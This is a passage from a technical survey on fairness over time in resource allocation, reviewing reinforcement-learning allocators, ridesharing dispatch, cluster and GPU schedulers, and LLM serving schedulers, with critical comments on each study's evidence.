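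ELF uses part of the data to choose a rule and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't establish with enough confidence that the rule meets the fairness condition, ELF returns no rule. Weber and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unfair rule stays below a limit the user sets, and that, given enough data, ELF will find a fair rule if one exists.

A test of ELF used records of young people in American foster care to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving. It required that neither Black nor white youths end up worse off than under the existing classifier. ELF always met this requirement, while methods that enforced five kinds of per-round fairness regularly failed it for at least one group. With 1,000 records, ELF's predictions were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the other methods, and the difference shrank with more data.

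Weber and colleagues generated the delayed effects in this test with a formula in which predicting that somebody will find a job improves that person's later outcome, so the test can't show how predictions affect real foster youths. The condition is also modest, since both groups can do better than before while the gap between them grows.

ELF's guarantee holds only if people respond to decisions as they did when the data was collected, which is a strong assumption when outcomes take years to appear. The old rule must also have given every kind of applicant some chance of receiving each decision the new rule might make. A bank that has always refused everyone below a fixed score has no record of what loans would have done for them, and they are the people a fairness correction would affect most. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) finds in simulated lending that learning methods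 designed to be fair can miss unfairness in the whole population when they have repayment data only for accepted applicants.

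## Simulated allocators trained to be fair

A lender may wait years to learn how a loan affected the borrower, but in a simulation an allocator can try millions of allocations and see the results immediately. Reinforcement learning uses such trials to train a program. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns which actions lead to the most reward over time, including rewards that arrive much later. Most such programs learn to maximize total utility. To make one fairer, its designer can correct its choices round by round or train it to produce fair totals from the start.

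### Correcting a ridesharing fleet match by match

A ridesharing company may collect a minute's worth of requests and assign them to vehicles together. A trip to a quiet suburb may leave a vehicle waiting a long time for its next passenger, so modern dispatching systems score each possible match by its immediate reward plus a learned estimate of the vehicle's later rewards. An integer linear program, a standard method for optimizing yes-or-no choices, then finds the set of matches with the highest total score.

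Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, leave these estimates alone and add a fairness term to each score. They group passengers by the neighbourhoods they travel between. If $z_g$ is the share of group $g$'s past requests that got a ride, and $\bar z$ is the average of these shares, the new score for giving vehicle $i$ the set of requests $a$ is

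$$s(i,a)+\beta\sum_{r\in a}\big(\bar z-z_{g(r)}\big),$$

where $g(r)$ is the group that request $r$ belongs to and $\beta$ is the weight on fairness.

Suppose one vehicle can take either a downtown passenger, with a score of 1, or a suburban passenger, with a score of 0.9. So far, 80% of requests in the downtown passenger's group have received a ride, compared with 50% in the suburban passenger's group and an average of 70% over all groups. With $\beta=0.5$, the scores become 0.95 and 1, so the suburban passenger gets the ride. A milder version, which adds bonuses for poorly served groups but no penalties for the others, would produce a tie.

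The fairness term approximates the change that would reduce the variance of service rates fastest, so the dispatcher corrects unfairness greedily, even though it plans ahead for efficiency. A similar term raises the scores of matches for drivers who have earned less than average.

Kumar and his co-authors simulated a day in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles and real taxi requests. They compared their corrections with FairNN, a dispatcher trained with variance in its objective. For passengers, the bonus-only version was about as fair as FairNN and served many more requests. When FairNN and the version with penalties both served about 65% of requests, FairNN did better. For drivers, both versions did better than FairNN.

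They also tried 175 combinations of weights for passengers and drivers together. Fifteen of these, all with small weights, beat the uncorrected dispatcher on all five measures, which were the overall service rate and two measures of fairness for each side. With so many combinations tested, some of these improvements may be due to chance.

A short-sighted correction beat a system trained for fairness. Kumar (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Temporal Resource Allocation*, attributes this to the training objective. After thousands of trips, one more hardly changes the variance, so the fairness part of the objective has less effect as the day goes on. Kumar also tried adding the greedy fairness term to the training reward, but this helped very little because the terms from successive rounds don't add up to the fairness of the whole day. The comparison is therefore evidence against one way of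 training for fairness, not against planning. Kumar and colleagues accept that planning would do better where a worse match now leads to fairer results later, but they expect such cases to be rare.

### Giving the learner a memory and a reward

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. A list of free vehicles and waiting passengers doesn't meet this condition if the goal is fair totals, because it leaves out who has already had a ride. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call such goals non-Markovian, meaning they depend on history as well as the present state. They therefore add a memory to the state, such as each person's total so far.

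They also prove which records a finite memory can keep. A record must have finitely many possible values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to compute it by reading the history once. For example, a finite memory can keep the name of the last person to get a doughnut, but not a running total over an unlimited period. If the period has a known end, it can keep the total too, because the total can only get so large.

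The designer must also decide when to judge fairness. Suppose countries A and B each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months and then 20,000 a month to B, while another sends 10,000 a month to each. The totals are equal, but under the first plan B receives nothing for the first two months. Alamdari and her co-authors distinguish fairness at the end, fairness at regular intervals, and fairness at every step.

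A designer can settle this question unintentionally through the choice of reward. Let $F_t$ be the fairness of the totals after $t$ steps. If the reward for each step is the change it causes, $F_{t+1}-F_t$, the rewards over $T$ steps add up to $F_T-F_0$, so only the final totals matter and the two vaccine plans tie. The second plan scores higher if the reward at each step is instead the level $F_{t+1}$.

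However, most learners count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Over an unlimited period,

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t(F_{t+1}-F_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tF_{t+1}-F_0 ,$$

so the two rewards then rank policies in the same way. A designer who rewards changes but discounts the future is therefore also asking for fairness along the way.

A memory slows learning because the program encounters the same situation with many different past totals. Alamdari and colleagues make use of the fact that these totals usually don't affect what happens next. If a customer takes a doughnut when the totals are 4 and 2, the program can also calculate what the new totals and reward would have been if they had started at 5 and 3. In their main test, each real step produced up to 32 imagined steps.

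The test simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. A doughnut given to an absent customer goes to waste. With the imagined steps, the program achieved higher Nash welfare, summed over the episode, than learners with other kinds of memory. It also did best in a small lending simulation where repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit score, as in the models of the previous section. But the best policy in the doughnut shop is to serve customers in turn, which greedy correction would also do. The experiment therefore compares ways of learning, but gives little evidence about whether a trained planner beats a simple rule.

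Some planning problems can be solved without trial and error. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) trains a neural network on whole sampled sequences of arrivals to divide the resources at each arrival. The training method works backwards from a combined score for fairness and efficiency to adjust every decision in the sequence. The score must change smoothly with the allocations, so the method suits processor time better than jobs that only one person can hold.

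### Local estimates and a central decision

Ten agents with five options each have almost 10 million joint choices, too many for a program to learn the value of each one separately. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, divide the work between the agents and a central allocator:

1. Each agent estimates the long-term value of its own options from what it can observe, including how far ahead or behind it is.
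2. The allocator solves an integer program that gives each agent one option and maximizes the sum of the estimates within the resource limits.
3. Each agent then receives a reward for its own utility and another for its part in the change in fairness.
4. The agent moves its estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its part in the best next allocation.

When fairness is the negative of the variance, agent $i$'s part is the change in $-\frac1n(z_i-\bar z)^2$, where $z_i$ is the agent's total and $\bar z$ is the average of all $n$ totals. Each agent therefore needs only its own total and the average to calculate its part.

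DECAF comes in three versions. Joint training produces one combined estimate of utility and fairness, with a fixed weight $\beta$ on fairness, so changing the weight requires retraining. Split training produces separate estimates of utility and fairness, so the user can change the weight afterwards. In one test, three split models covered nearly the whole range of tradeoffs. Fair-only training takes an existing utility estimate and learns only the fairness part. It sometimes does worse at intermediate weights, probably because the fairer policy leads to situations that were rare when the utility estimate was trained.

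### A job that must stand idle

DECAF's JobAlloc task shows most clearly why an allocator might need to look ahead. Four workers share one job for 100 steps, and whoever holds it earns 1 per step. A worker can take the job only if it is free at the start of the step, so the holder must leave it idle for one step before another worker can take it.

If one worker never leaves, the total is 100 and the other three get nothing. Changing workers after every step of work wastes half the time. The best equal division gives each worker one shift of 24 steps, for a total of 96. The three handovers take three steps, and one is left over.

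A one-step rule can't find this schedule. If it maximizes any welfare function that rises when somebody gains, the first worker stays forever, because staying adds 1 to that worker's total while leaving adds nothing to anyone's. If it minimizes variance, nobody ever takes the job, because everyone starts at zero, which is perfectly equal. Greedy correction worked for the base station partly because serving one phone didn't change the options in the next slot, but here each allocation affects which options are available next.

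How far the allocator must look ahead depends on the fairness measure. Suppose worker A has held the job for 25 steps and workers B, C and D have nothing. If the allocator leaves A, Nash welfare (with a small constant added to each total to avoid zeros) rises two steps later, when B has worked once. Egalitarian welfare, which is the smallest total, stays at zero until B, C and D have all worked, which takes at least six steps.

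Kumar and Yeoh compared DECAF with two other learned methods. FEN trains each agent to switch between selfish and fair behaviour, and SOTO trains agents directly on a welfare function. The first three rows of the table follow from the rules of the task, and the rest are average test results.

| Policy | Total utility | Worst-off worker | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker keeps the job | 100 | 0 | 1,875 |
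| New worker after every step of work | 50 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Four equal shifts | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| DECAF, joint | 96.3 | 21.8 | 4.4 |
| DECAF, split | 95.8 | 22.2 | 2.5 |
| DECAF, fair-only | 96.0 | 22.7 | 1.5 |
| FEN | 99.9 | 0 | 1,840 |
| SOTO, Nash welfare | 94.4 | 3.5 | 923 |
| SOTO, weighted towards the worst-off | 90.9 | 10.6 | 422 |

All three versions of DECAF come close to the ideal schedule. They avoid the variance trap partly because Kumar and Yeoh start the agents with small random totals, so doing nothing no longer looks perfectly fair.

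But the table doesn't measure the value of planning. FEN and SOTO also learn from later rewards, and they fail for other reasons. They were designed for agents who act without a central allocator, and Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to the limits that one imposes. Isolating the effect of planning would require comparing DECAF with a copy that looks only one step ahead. The argument that planning matters here is based on the structure of the task, and the table shows that a program can learn to plan.

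Results on other tasks are more mixed. In one task, ten agents race for three resources at a time, and each success makes an agent faster. Split training gave a total of 108 and left the worst-off agent with 8.9, compared with 43 and 1.7 for the better version of SOTO. Joint training gave a higher total, 140, but left the worst-off agent with 3.6. In another task, one of five agents gets a unit at each step. Split training left the worst-off agent with 12% of the units, compared with 15% under FEN and SOTO.

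In a version of the job task where workers move around a grid, SOTO trained with one of its objectives learned a policy under which nobody ever took the job. This policy had a variance of zero, the best in the comparison, which is another example of the levelling-down problem.

### Correcting without new training

In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) return to correcting existing estimates. Their method, GIFF, extends the ridesharing approach to other tasks and fairness measures. It calculates each action's fairness gain, which is how much fairer the totals would be if the agent received all of the action's estimated long-term value at once.

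In the job task, the gain isn't enough to make the holder leave, since staying always has a positive gain under the welfare functions they tried. GIFF therefore also compares the agent's gain with the average gain if another agent took the same resource. If $Q$ is the estimated value of an action, $Q_{\min}$ that of the agent's worst option, $G$ the fairness gain and $\bar G$ the average gain for the others, the corrected value is

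$$(1-\beta)\,Q+\beta\big[G+\delta\,(G-\bar G)(Q-Q_{\min})\big].$$

Suppose A has a total of 30 and B, C and D have 5 each. Holding the job is worth an estimated 10 to anyone, and leaving it is worth nothing. With the sum of logarithms, A's fairness gain is $\log(40/30)$, or 0.29, while each of the others would gain $\log(15/5)$, or 1.10, so the last term is $-8.1\,\delta$. If all the weight is on fairness, A leaves as soon as $\delta$ exceeds about 0.035. Once the job is free, the corrected value is positive for B, C and D, so one of them takes it.

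GIFF succeeds by giving credit for the first step, without simulating the handover. This was the alternative to looking ahead in the mobile clinic example. With suitable settings, GIFF came close to the ideal total of 96, so training for fairness isn't always necessary when the ordinary one-step rule fails. However, Kumar and Yeoh found those settings by trying many combinations of $\beta$ and $\delta$ on the task and looking at the results of whole episodes. The tuning therefore adds some foresight. Settings that put too much weight on the correction led to wasteful turn-taking.

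Adding up the changes in fairness from each agent's gain could be misleading when several agents gain at once. Suppose two agents with equal totals each receive 1. Either gain alone would increase the variance by 0.25, but together they leave it unchanged. For variance and several welfare functions, Kumar and Yeoh prove that the sum never overstates the true improvement, provided the estimates are exact and no agent loses utility.

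GIFF was also tested on four hours of Manhattan ride requests, using the same trained estimates as the earlier incentives. For passengers, GIFF did better than the original incentives, while the bonus-only versions of the two methods performed about equally. The difference was larger for drivers. As the weight on fairness increased, GIFF kept making the number of trips per driver more equal, whereas the earlier bonus-only method eventually made it more unequal than it was with no correction.

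A further test used records of 13,940 households seeking help with homelessness. A statistical model had estimated each household's chance of becoming homeless again after each of four kinds of help. GIFF assigned the available places month by month, with the goal of equalizing the average risk between groups. Kumar and Yeoh repeated this for 38 ways of grouping households, such as by race or family size, and GIFF cut the Gini coefficient by 60% for 90% of them. It was also more reliable than the ridesharing incentives, which they adapted for comparison. Equalizing risks can mean raising them for the safer groups, so Kumar and Yeoh also tracked how much the overall risk increased.

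### A memory that fades

A memory of running totals creates a practical problem, because the totals keep growing. After 10,000 steps an agent's total may be in the thousands, and the learner may have had little practice with numbers that large. In their paper on past-discounting, Kumar and Yeoh replace the total with

$$Z_i^t=\gamma_p Z_i^{t-1}+u_i^t ,$$

where $u_i^t$ is the utility that agent $i$ receives at step $t$ and $\gamma_p$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma_p=0$ there is no memory, and with $\gamma_p=1$ nothing fades. Apart from scale, this is the exponential smoothing used in wireless scheduling.

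If utility is at most $u_{\max}$ per step, the memory can't exceed

$$u_{\max}(1+\gamma_p+\gamma_p^2+\cdots)=\frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p},$$

however long the period lasts. The half-life is the number of steps after which a past utility counts half as much, $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma_p$.

| $\gamma_p$ | Half-life in steps | Largest possible memory if $u_{\max}=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
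| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

Using average utility per step instead of totals keeps the numbers small, but by step 10,000, one allocation can change an ordinary average by at most 0.0001, so the learner gets almost no signal from it. In a discounted average with $\gamma_p=0.99$, the latest step always has a weight of at least 0.01.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with ten agents and two indivisible resources per step. Each agent's need for a resource, which was also the utility of receiving it, was a random number between 0 and 1, or between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged agents. The reward put 90% of the weight on the change in fairness and 10% on utility. Episodes lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh ran each setting ten times and measured the results by the agents' true totals, without discounting.

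Agents without memory stayed very unequal at every run length, because the allocator learned to favour the two advantaged agents. Full memory worked well up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than no memory. Discounted memory still produced fairly equal totals at 10,000 steps. A $\gamma_p$ of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, while egalitarian welfare needed 0.99, probably because its reward changes only when the worst-off agent's position does.

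Every run had a million training steps, which is 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Every kind of memory was trained on the same small number of long episodes, so the shortage doesn't explain why discounting helped. But it may explain why full memory failed so completely, and Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that full memory might succeed with much more training.

An allocator may also be able to keep a full record in a more convenient form. To equalize totals, it needs only the difference between each agent's total and the lowest total, and these differences stay small if it works well. Alamdari and colleagues used this kind of memory in their lending test.

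The proportional fair rule, applied to needs and past totals, might have made learning unnecessary, because this test meets the conditions under which greedy correction approaches the best long-run Nash welfare. The rule requires no training and could use the full record at any length. The experiment is good evidence that discounting helps this kind of learner, but it doesn't show that fair allocators in general must forget the past.

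### Whether to forget old inequality

Kumar and Yeoh also argue that forgetting can be fairer, using an example in which Alice is alone for ten rounds before Bob joins. If each round has one item worth 1, and the allocator gives it to whoever has the lower remembered total, Bob gets the next ten items with full memory, but with $\gamma_p=0.9$ he gets only five before Alice gets another.

Discounting makes more difference when the head start is long. If Alice has been alone for 1,000 rounds, Bob gets the next 1,000 items with full memory, but only the next 69 with $\gamma_p=0.99$. However long Alice was alone, Bob gets everything for at most about one half-life. The designer can therefore choose $\gamma_p$ by deciding how long existing members should have to wait when somebody new arrives.

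But the memory stores only totals, not how they arose. If Bob had been there for all 1,000 rounds and the allocator had unfairly ignored him, discounting would still give him only 69 items before treating the two as equals, leaving him more than 900 items behind. A better way to handle late arrivals is to start the newcomer at a suitable level, as wireless schedulers can do, or to count only the rounds in which both people were present. Either method protects Alice and still lets the allocator fully compensate people it neglected.

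Kumar and Yeoh support discounting with research on human judgment. They cite studies in which people became more willing to forgive a wrong as time passed, and a theory that people think about distant events more abstractly. They also cite work on how people discount outcomes over time, though most of that work concerns future rewards.

This evidence is indirect. Forgiving someone doesn't mean believing they owe nothing, and a study of forgiveness after a personal wrong doesn't show how a health service should treat a region it underfunded for decades. One of the studies compares how victims and perpetrators respond to violence between groups, and the two have opposite interests in how long it is remembered. Even if most people discount old unfairness, those who suffered it may reasonably object to an allocator that does the same. Kumar and Yeoh themselves say that a full record is especially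 relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

A designer can discount past allocations to make learning easier without accepting discounting as a moral principle. In the ten-agent test, an allocator that learned from a fading memory of past allocations still produced fairly equal totals over the whole period, because it began correcting imbalances from the start of each episode. If a large inequality already exists, the memory of it will fade before the allocator has corrected it.

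## Schedulers tested on real computing workloads

Computing clusters are a harder test of these approaches because forecasts are often wrong and moving a job between machines takes time. Designers must also decide what period fairness should cover, since someone who submits a job that runs for hours usually cares about when it finishes rather than how many processors it has at any given moment.

Finish-time fairness measures this directly. In the version that Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Shockwave*, use, a job's score is

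$$\rho=\frac{\text{time the job took to finish}}{N\times\text{time it would take alone}},$$

where $N$ is the number of jobs competing for the cluster. A job that needs two hours alone and competes with two others has a fair time of six hours. If it finishes after nine, $\rho$ is 1.5, and any score above 1 means that the job would have done better with its own $1/N$ of the cluster.

This measure lets the scheduler divide resources very unequally at any given moment. Serving jobs one after another can finish some sooner and none later, as with the two phones downloading files.

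### Postponing tasks that can wait

A data-analysis job consists of many tasks, some of which can't start until others have finished, so a job often holds processors that it doesn't need yet. Grandl, Chowdhury and colleagues (2016), in *Altruistic Scheduling in Multi-Resource Clusters*, present Carbyne, a scheduler that lends them out:

1. Carbyne gives each job a fair share under dominant resource fairness (DRF), which equalizes the jobs' shares of whichever resource each needs most.
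2. It calculates when each job would finish with that share, works backwards from the finish, and starts only the tasks that can't wait.
3. It offers everything left over to the jobs closest to completion, then fills any remaining gaps with whatever tasks fit.

Suppose one job has three tasks that each need 21% of the cluster for one time unit, two small tasks that each need 8% for half a unit, and a short final task that must wait for the other five. A second job has two tasks that each need 29% for one unit. If each job gets half the cluster, the first finishes after 2.1 units. The second can run only one task at a time, so it finishes after 2. If the first job postpones its two small tasks, two of its 21% tasks can run at the same time as both of the second job's tasks, filling the cluster exactly. The second job then finishes after 1 unit, and the first still finishes after 2.1.

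Grandl and colleagues prove that lending never delays a job if no jobs arrive or leave. When new jobs arrive, every job's share shrinks, and a job that has postponed its tasks may be unable to catch up.

They tested Carbyne on 100 machines with TPC-DS, a standard set of database queries. In the first test, all the jobs arrived together. The fairness column gives Jain's index,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2},$$

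which is 1 when all $n$ jobs get equal amounts $x_i$ and $1/n$ when one job gets everything.

| Scheduler | Average Jain's index | Average completion time | Time to finish all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 0.86 | 1,224 s | 5,478 s |
| Carbyne | 0.81 | 814 s | 4,492 s |
| Shortest job first | 0.64 | 769 s | 6,210 s |
| Tetris (packs tasks tightly) | 0.74 | 1,123 s | 4,356 s |

Carbyne comes second in every column, while each of the other schedulers is best in one and clearly worse in the others. DRF's average completion time is 1.50 times Carbyne's, and DRF takes 1.22 times as long to finish all the jobs. The paper's abstract gives these ratios as 1.59 and 1.26, but those are DRF's ratios to the best scheduler in each column, not to Carbyne.

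The fairness figures also depend on the interval over which the index is calculated, and Grandl and colleagues used 60 seconds. If two jobs took turns using the whole cluster for 30 seconds each, the index would be 1 over each minute but only 0.5 over each turn.

When jobs arrived one after another, Carbyne's advantages over DRF were slightly smaller, at 1.42 and 1.21. About 16% of jobs took longer than under the rival schedulers. The worst-affected job took 1.6 times as long, and up to 4% of jobs took over 25% longer. Large jobs that competed with many small ones were the most likely to be slowed. The no-delay theorem is therefore a poor guide to a live cluster, although most users would still gain from switching to Carbyne.

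Carbyne relies on estimates of how long tasks will take and what resources they will use, based on earlier runs. In simulations where these estimates were off by up to 50% in either direction, it was still about as fast as DRF or faster. Underestimates reduced its lead because they made the cluster look emptier than it was, so there was less reason to postpone tasks.

### Credits on recorded cloud demand

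Karma, a scheduler by Vuppalapati and colleagues, uses a record of past lending and makes no forecasts. It guarantees each user a fraction $\alpha$ of their fair share in every round and puts the rest into a common pool. Users earn credits for what they contribute to the pool and for any guaranteed units that others borrow, and they spend one credit on each unit they borrow. When the pool runs short, the users with the most credits borrow first. Zahedi and Freeman point out that Karma with $\alpha=0$ is the same as dynamic max-min fairness, so it is a form of greedy correction.

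In a five-round example much like the one with the three labs, each of three users needs 10 units in total. Per-round max-min fairness gives them 10, 9 and 5 units, while Karma gives each user 8.

Vuppalapati and colleagues then ran Karma on Amazon's cloud, using the recorded memory demands of 100 randomly chosen customers of Snowflake, a database company, over 15 minutes. They divided the time into 900 one-second rounds. The users shared a fast memory cache, and any data that didn't fit went to storage that was 50 to 100 times slower.

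| Measure | Per-round max-min fairness | Karma ($\alpha=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest user's throughput relative to the slowest's | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Highest share of demand met relative to the lowest | 4 | 1.5 |
| Cache in use | about 95% | about 95% |

With fixed shares, the first ratio was 7.8. Karma produced more equal results than per-round max-min fairness, with about the same total throughput. Lowering $\alpha$ made the totals fairer still. Even with $\alpha=1$, Karma was fairer than the per-round rule because it still used credits to decide who got the spare memory.

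This is strong evidence that a memory of past allocations helps when demand is erratic. It is not much evidence for or against planning, since neither alternative takes past or future allocations into account. The sample also covers only 15 minutes. In that time, users whose demand rises and falls within seconds have many chances to borrow back what they lent, but a team that is busy for one week a month would have to wait much longer.

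### Training jobs that speed up midway

Zheng and colleagues designed Shockwave for clusters of GPUs, the chips that train most neural networks. Training goes through the same data many times in small batches, and many researchers enlarge the batches partway through. Each pass then takes less time, so a job's early speed is a bad guide to when it should finish.

Suppose four jobs share a cluster, and one of them would take ten hours alone at its initial speed. The scheduler sets its fair time at four times that, or 40 hours. But the job becomes four times as fast after its first two hours of running, so it needs only four hours alone, and its fair time should be 16 hours. A scheduler that relies on the first estimate can leave the job waiting for 28 hours and still predict that it will finish within 40. The job then runs alone for four hours and finishes after 32, which is twice its correct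 fair time. Updating the estimate when the job speeds up doesn't help, because 30 hours have already passed.

One job in the workload enlarged its batches on three occasions and became up to 1.7 times as fast. It finished at 2.07 times its fair time under Themis, a scheduler that updates its estimates after each change, and at 3.07 times under a scheduler that ignored the changes. The wrong estimate cannot explain all of this delay, because a job that met a deadline based on its initial speed would finish at no more than 1.7 times its fair time. Themis gives priority to jobs that have fallen behind but doesn't guarantee that they finish on time, so competition from other jobs probably accounts for the rest.

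Shockwave treats the cluster as a market in which every job has the same budget to spend on GPU time. If a GPU will bring a job one unit of progress in each of the next ten rounds and two in each of the ten after that, the whole period is worth 30 units in this market, while a calculation based on constant speed would give 20. The market's equilibrium maximizes Nash welfare over time. Proportional fair scheduling has the same aim, but jobs that end and change speed don't meet the conditions under which greedy correction is enough. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with perfect foresight and equal budgets, no job's $\rho$ exceeds 1.

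The working system only approximates this. It plans 20 two-minute rounds at a time and, leaving out scaling constants, maximizes

$$\sum_j \hat\rho_j^{\,5}\log P_j-\lambda H,$$

where $P_j$ is job $j$'s progress within the window, $\hat\rho_j$ its predicted finish-time score, and $H$ an estimate of how long all the jobs will take. A job with a predicted score of 1.5 counts 7.6 times as much as one with a score of 1. These scores cover each job's whole life, so they bring long-term fairness into a plan that looks only 40 minutes ahead.

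Shockwave predicts a job's speed from the rule the job uses to enlarge its batches. The timing of each increase isn't known in advance, so Shockwave's estimate splits the remaining training equally among the remaining phases and is corrected as each phase ends. Over 200 jobs, its run-time predictions were 84% accurate on average.

Zheng and colleagues tested Shockwave with 120 jobs on a real cluster of 32 GPUs. Gavel applies max-min fairness to each round, and AlloX aims for a low average completion time while protecting jobs that have fallen behind. The last two schedulers in the table ignore fairness. Times in the table are relative to Shockwave's.

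| Scheduler | Time to finish all jobs | Average completion time | Worst $\rho$ | Jobs with $\rho$ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shockwave | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 8% |
| Themis | 1.24 | 1.04 | 2.8 | 17% |
| Gavel | 1.37 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 27% |
| AlloX | 1.27 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Highest throughput in each round | 1.37 | 0.92 | 5.2 | 25% |
| Shortest total time | 1.01 | 1.70 | 5.8 | 71% |

Shockwave finished the workload about 1.3 times as fast as the three fair schedulers, and its worst ratio of actual to fair completion time was about half theirs. One job still took 1.8 times its fair time, although in theory no job should take longer than its fair time.

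Predicting changes in speed explains only part of this lead. When no job in a simulation changed speed, the three fair schedulers took 15% to 19% longer than Shockwave to finish all jobs, compared with 28% to 33% when every job changed speed. Their worst fairness scores were 1.6 to 1.95 times Shockwave's when speeds were constant, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times when every job changed speed. Much of the gain in fairness therefore seems to come from planning several rounds together and using a better objective.

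Forecast errors reduce efficiency faster than fairness. With random errors of 20% in predicted run times, the workload took 14% longer than with perfect predictions, which eliminated about half of Shockwave's lead. Errors of 100% eliminated all of it. The worst job's score rose by about 10% with errors of up to 60%, and by half with errors of 100%.

The comparison may also favour Shockwave because its designers tried a wide range of settings for it but ran Themis with its default filter. The filter determines how many jobs Themis considers in each round, starting with those furthest behind. Their three-job example shows that this filter affects both fairness and speed, so a tuned Themis might have narrowed the gap.

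Results depend heavily on what a scheduler may change. Pollux chooses each job's batch size and number of GPUs, and in simulation its average completion time was about a third of Shockwave's. But its worst score was 1.6 times Shockwave's, and it left far more jobs with a score above 1. It can also make the trained model less accurate, by 2 to 3 percentage points in one test. An operator who mainly wants jobs to finish quickly might still prefer it.

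More recently, Alibab and Barrak (2026), in *OAK*, added a correction for past waiting to Sia, a scheduler that maximizes useful training speed in each round. A job's score is

$$\sqrt{G\,r}\;K,$$

where $G$ is its expected training speed, $r$ falls as the job loses time to restarts, and $K$ grows exponentially with time spent waiting, up to a limit of 100. In their example, a job that has waited a long time scores 64.6 and a faster job that has barely waited scores 1.5. OAK doesn't look beyond the current round.

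In Alibab and Barrak's simulation of 12 GPUs with frequent failures, OAK cut average completion time by 34% to 58% and the longest completion time by 58% to 76% compared with Sia. But replacing an older estimate of restart overhead with their new one produced improvements of similar size on its own. The results are therefore good evidence for tracking restarts but weak evidence for correcting for waiting.

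### Whole answers or single words

Schedulers for language models share GPUs among users whose needs may differ. A user who asks an AI agent to summarize a hundred documents needs the finished summary, while someone chatting with a model reads each word as it appears. Many fair schedulers follow the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), a form of greedy correction that counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) it has processed for each user and serves whoever has had the fewest.

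Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, argue that agents should instead get as much of the GPU as they can use, one after another, in the order in which they would finish under equal sharing. Their scheduler works out this order with a virtual clock $V$, which advances by the amount of service that each active agent would receive under equal sharing. An agent that arrives at time $a$ and needs $C$ units of service gets the number

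$$F=V(a)+C,$$

and the scheduler serves the agent with the lowest number first. Later arrivals never change the number, so it has to calculate each one only once.

Suppose a GPU delivers 10 units of service per second. Agent 1 arrives at the start and needs 100 units, so its number is 100. Agent 2 arrives five seconds later, when the clock is at 50, and needs 60 units, so its number is 110. Under equal sharing, they would finish at the 15- and 16-second marks. Under Justitia, agent 1 keeps the whole GPU and finishes at 10 seconds, and agent 2 still finishes at 16.

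In a test with two real agents, this order cut the average completion time from 210 to 166 seconds without delaying either agent. In a larger test, 300 agents arrived according to a recorded pattern of requests. Their average completion time was 57.5% shorter than under VTC. 92% of them finished no later than they would have under VTC, and the longest delay among the rest was 26%. Serving the agents with the least remaining work first gave a similar average. In a separate test, however, that method could let a stream of small agents hold up a large one indefinitely, whereas Justitia limits the delay.

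Justitia has to predict how much service each agent will need, and its predictions were off by 53% on average. These errors seem to matter little, because a wrong prediction does harm only when it changes the order of the agents. Multiplying the true needs by random factors between one third and three raised the average completion time by only 9.5%.

The same order could be bad for a user who reads the answer as it is generated. In the example above, agent 2 gets nothing for its first five seconds, whereas equal sharing would have started on its answer at once. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines fairness for every token. If a user who stays within their fair share would receive a token after $d$ seconds on their own slice of the system, they must receive it within $d+\delta$ seconds on the shared system. Setting $\delta$ to zero amounts to giving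 every user a fixed slice, while a very large $\delta$ allows the delays of existing schedulers.

The FairInference scheduler gives each token a deadline and works on the most urgent tokens first. It also reserves some memory for users who stay within their share. In a test with one light user and one very heavy user, the light user waited as follows.

| Scheduler | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
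| FairInference | 3.2 s | 5.3 s |
| VTC | about 90 s | about 95 s |
| DLPM | about 100 s | about 105 s |
| No fairness rule | about 210 s | about 215 s |

DLPM is a fair scheduler that also tries to reuse stored results when requests begin with the same text. DLPM and similar fair schedulers can equalize service over a long period but still make a user with modest demand wait 90 seconds for the first word of a response. Bali and colleagues attribute such delays to high-demand users, whose requests fill the queue and push other users' stored results out of memory.

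A two-user test shows that these delays can happen but doesn't measure how common they are. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) introduced DLPM and reports that it avoided very long response times when one client sent inputs ten times as long as the others'. FairInference's guarantee applies only while new requests arrive below a certain rate. FairInference also has to estimate how fast each user's requests would run alone, because operators can't easily divide a GPU into exact slices.

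Tokens may also be the wrong unit. *Equinox* (2025) points out that many short requests and a few long ones can contain the same number of tokens but lead to very different waiting times and GPU use. Its scheduler keeps one counter for how well each user fares and another for how efficiently the hardware runs, and uses predictions to update both.

### From tests to routine use

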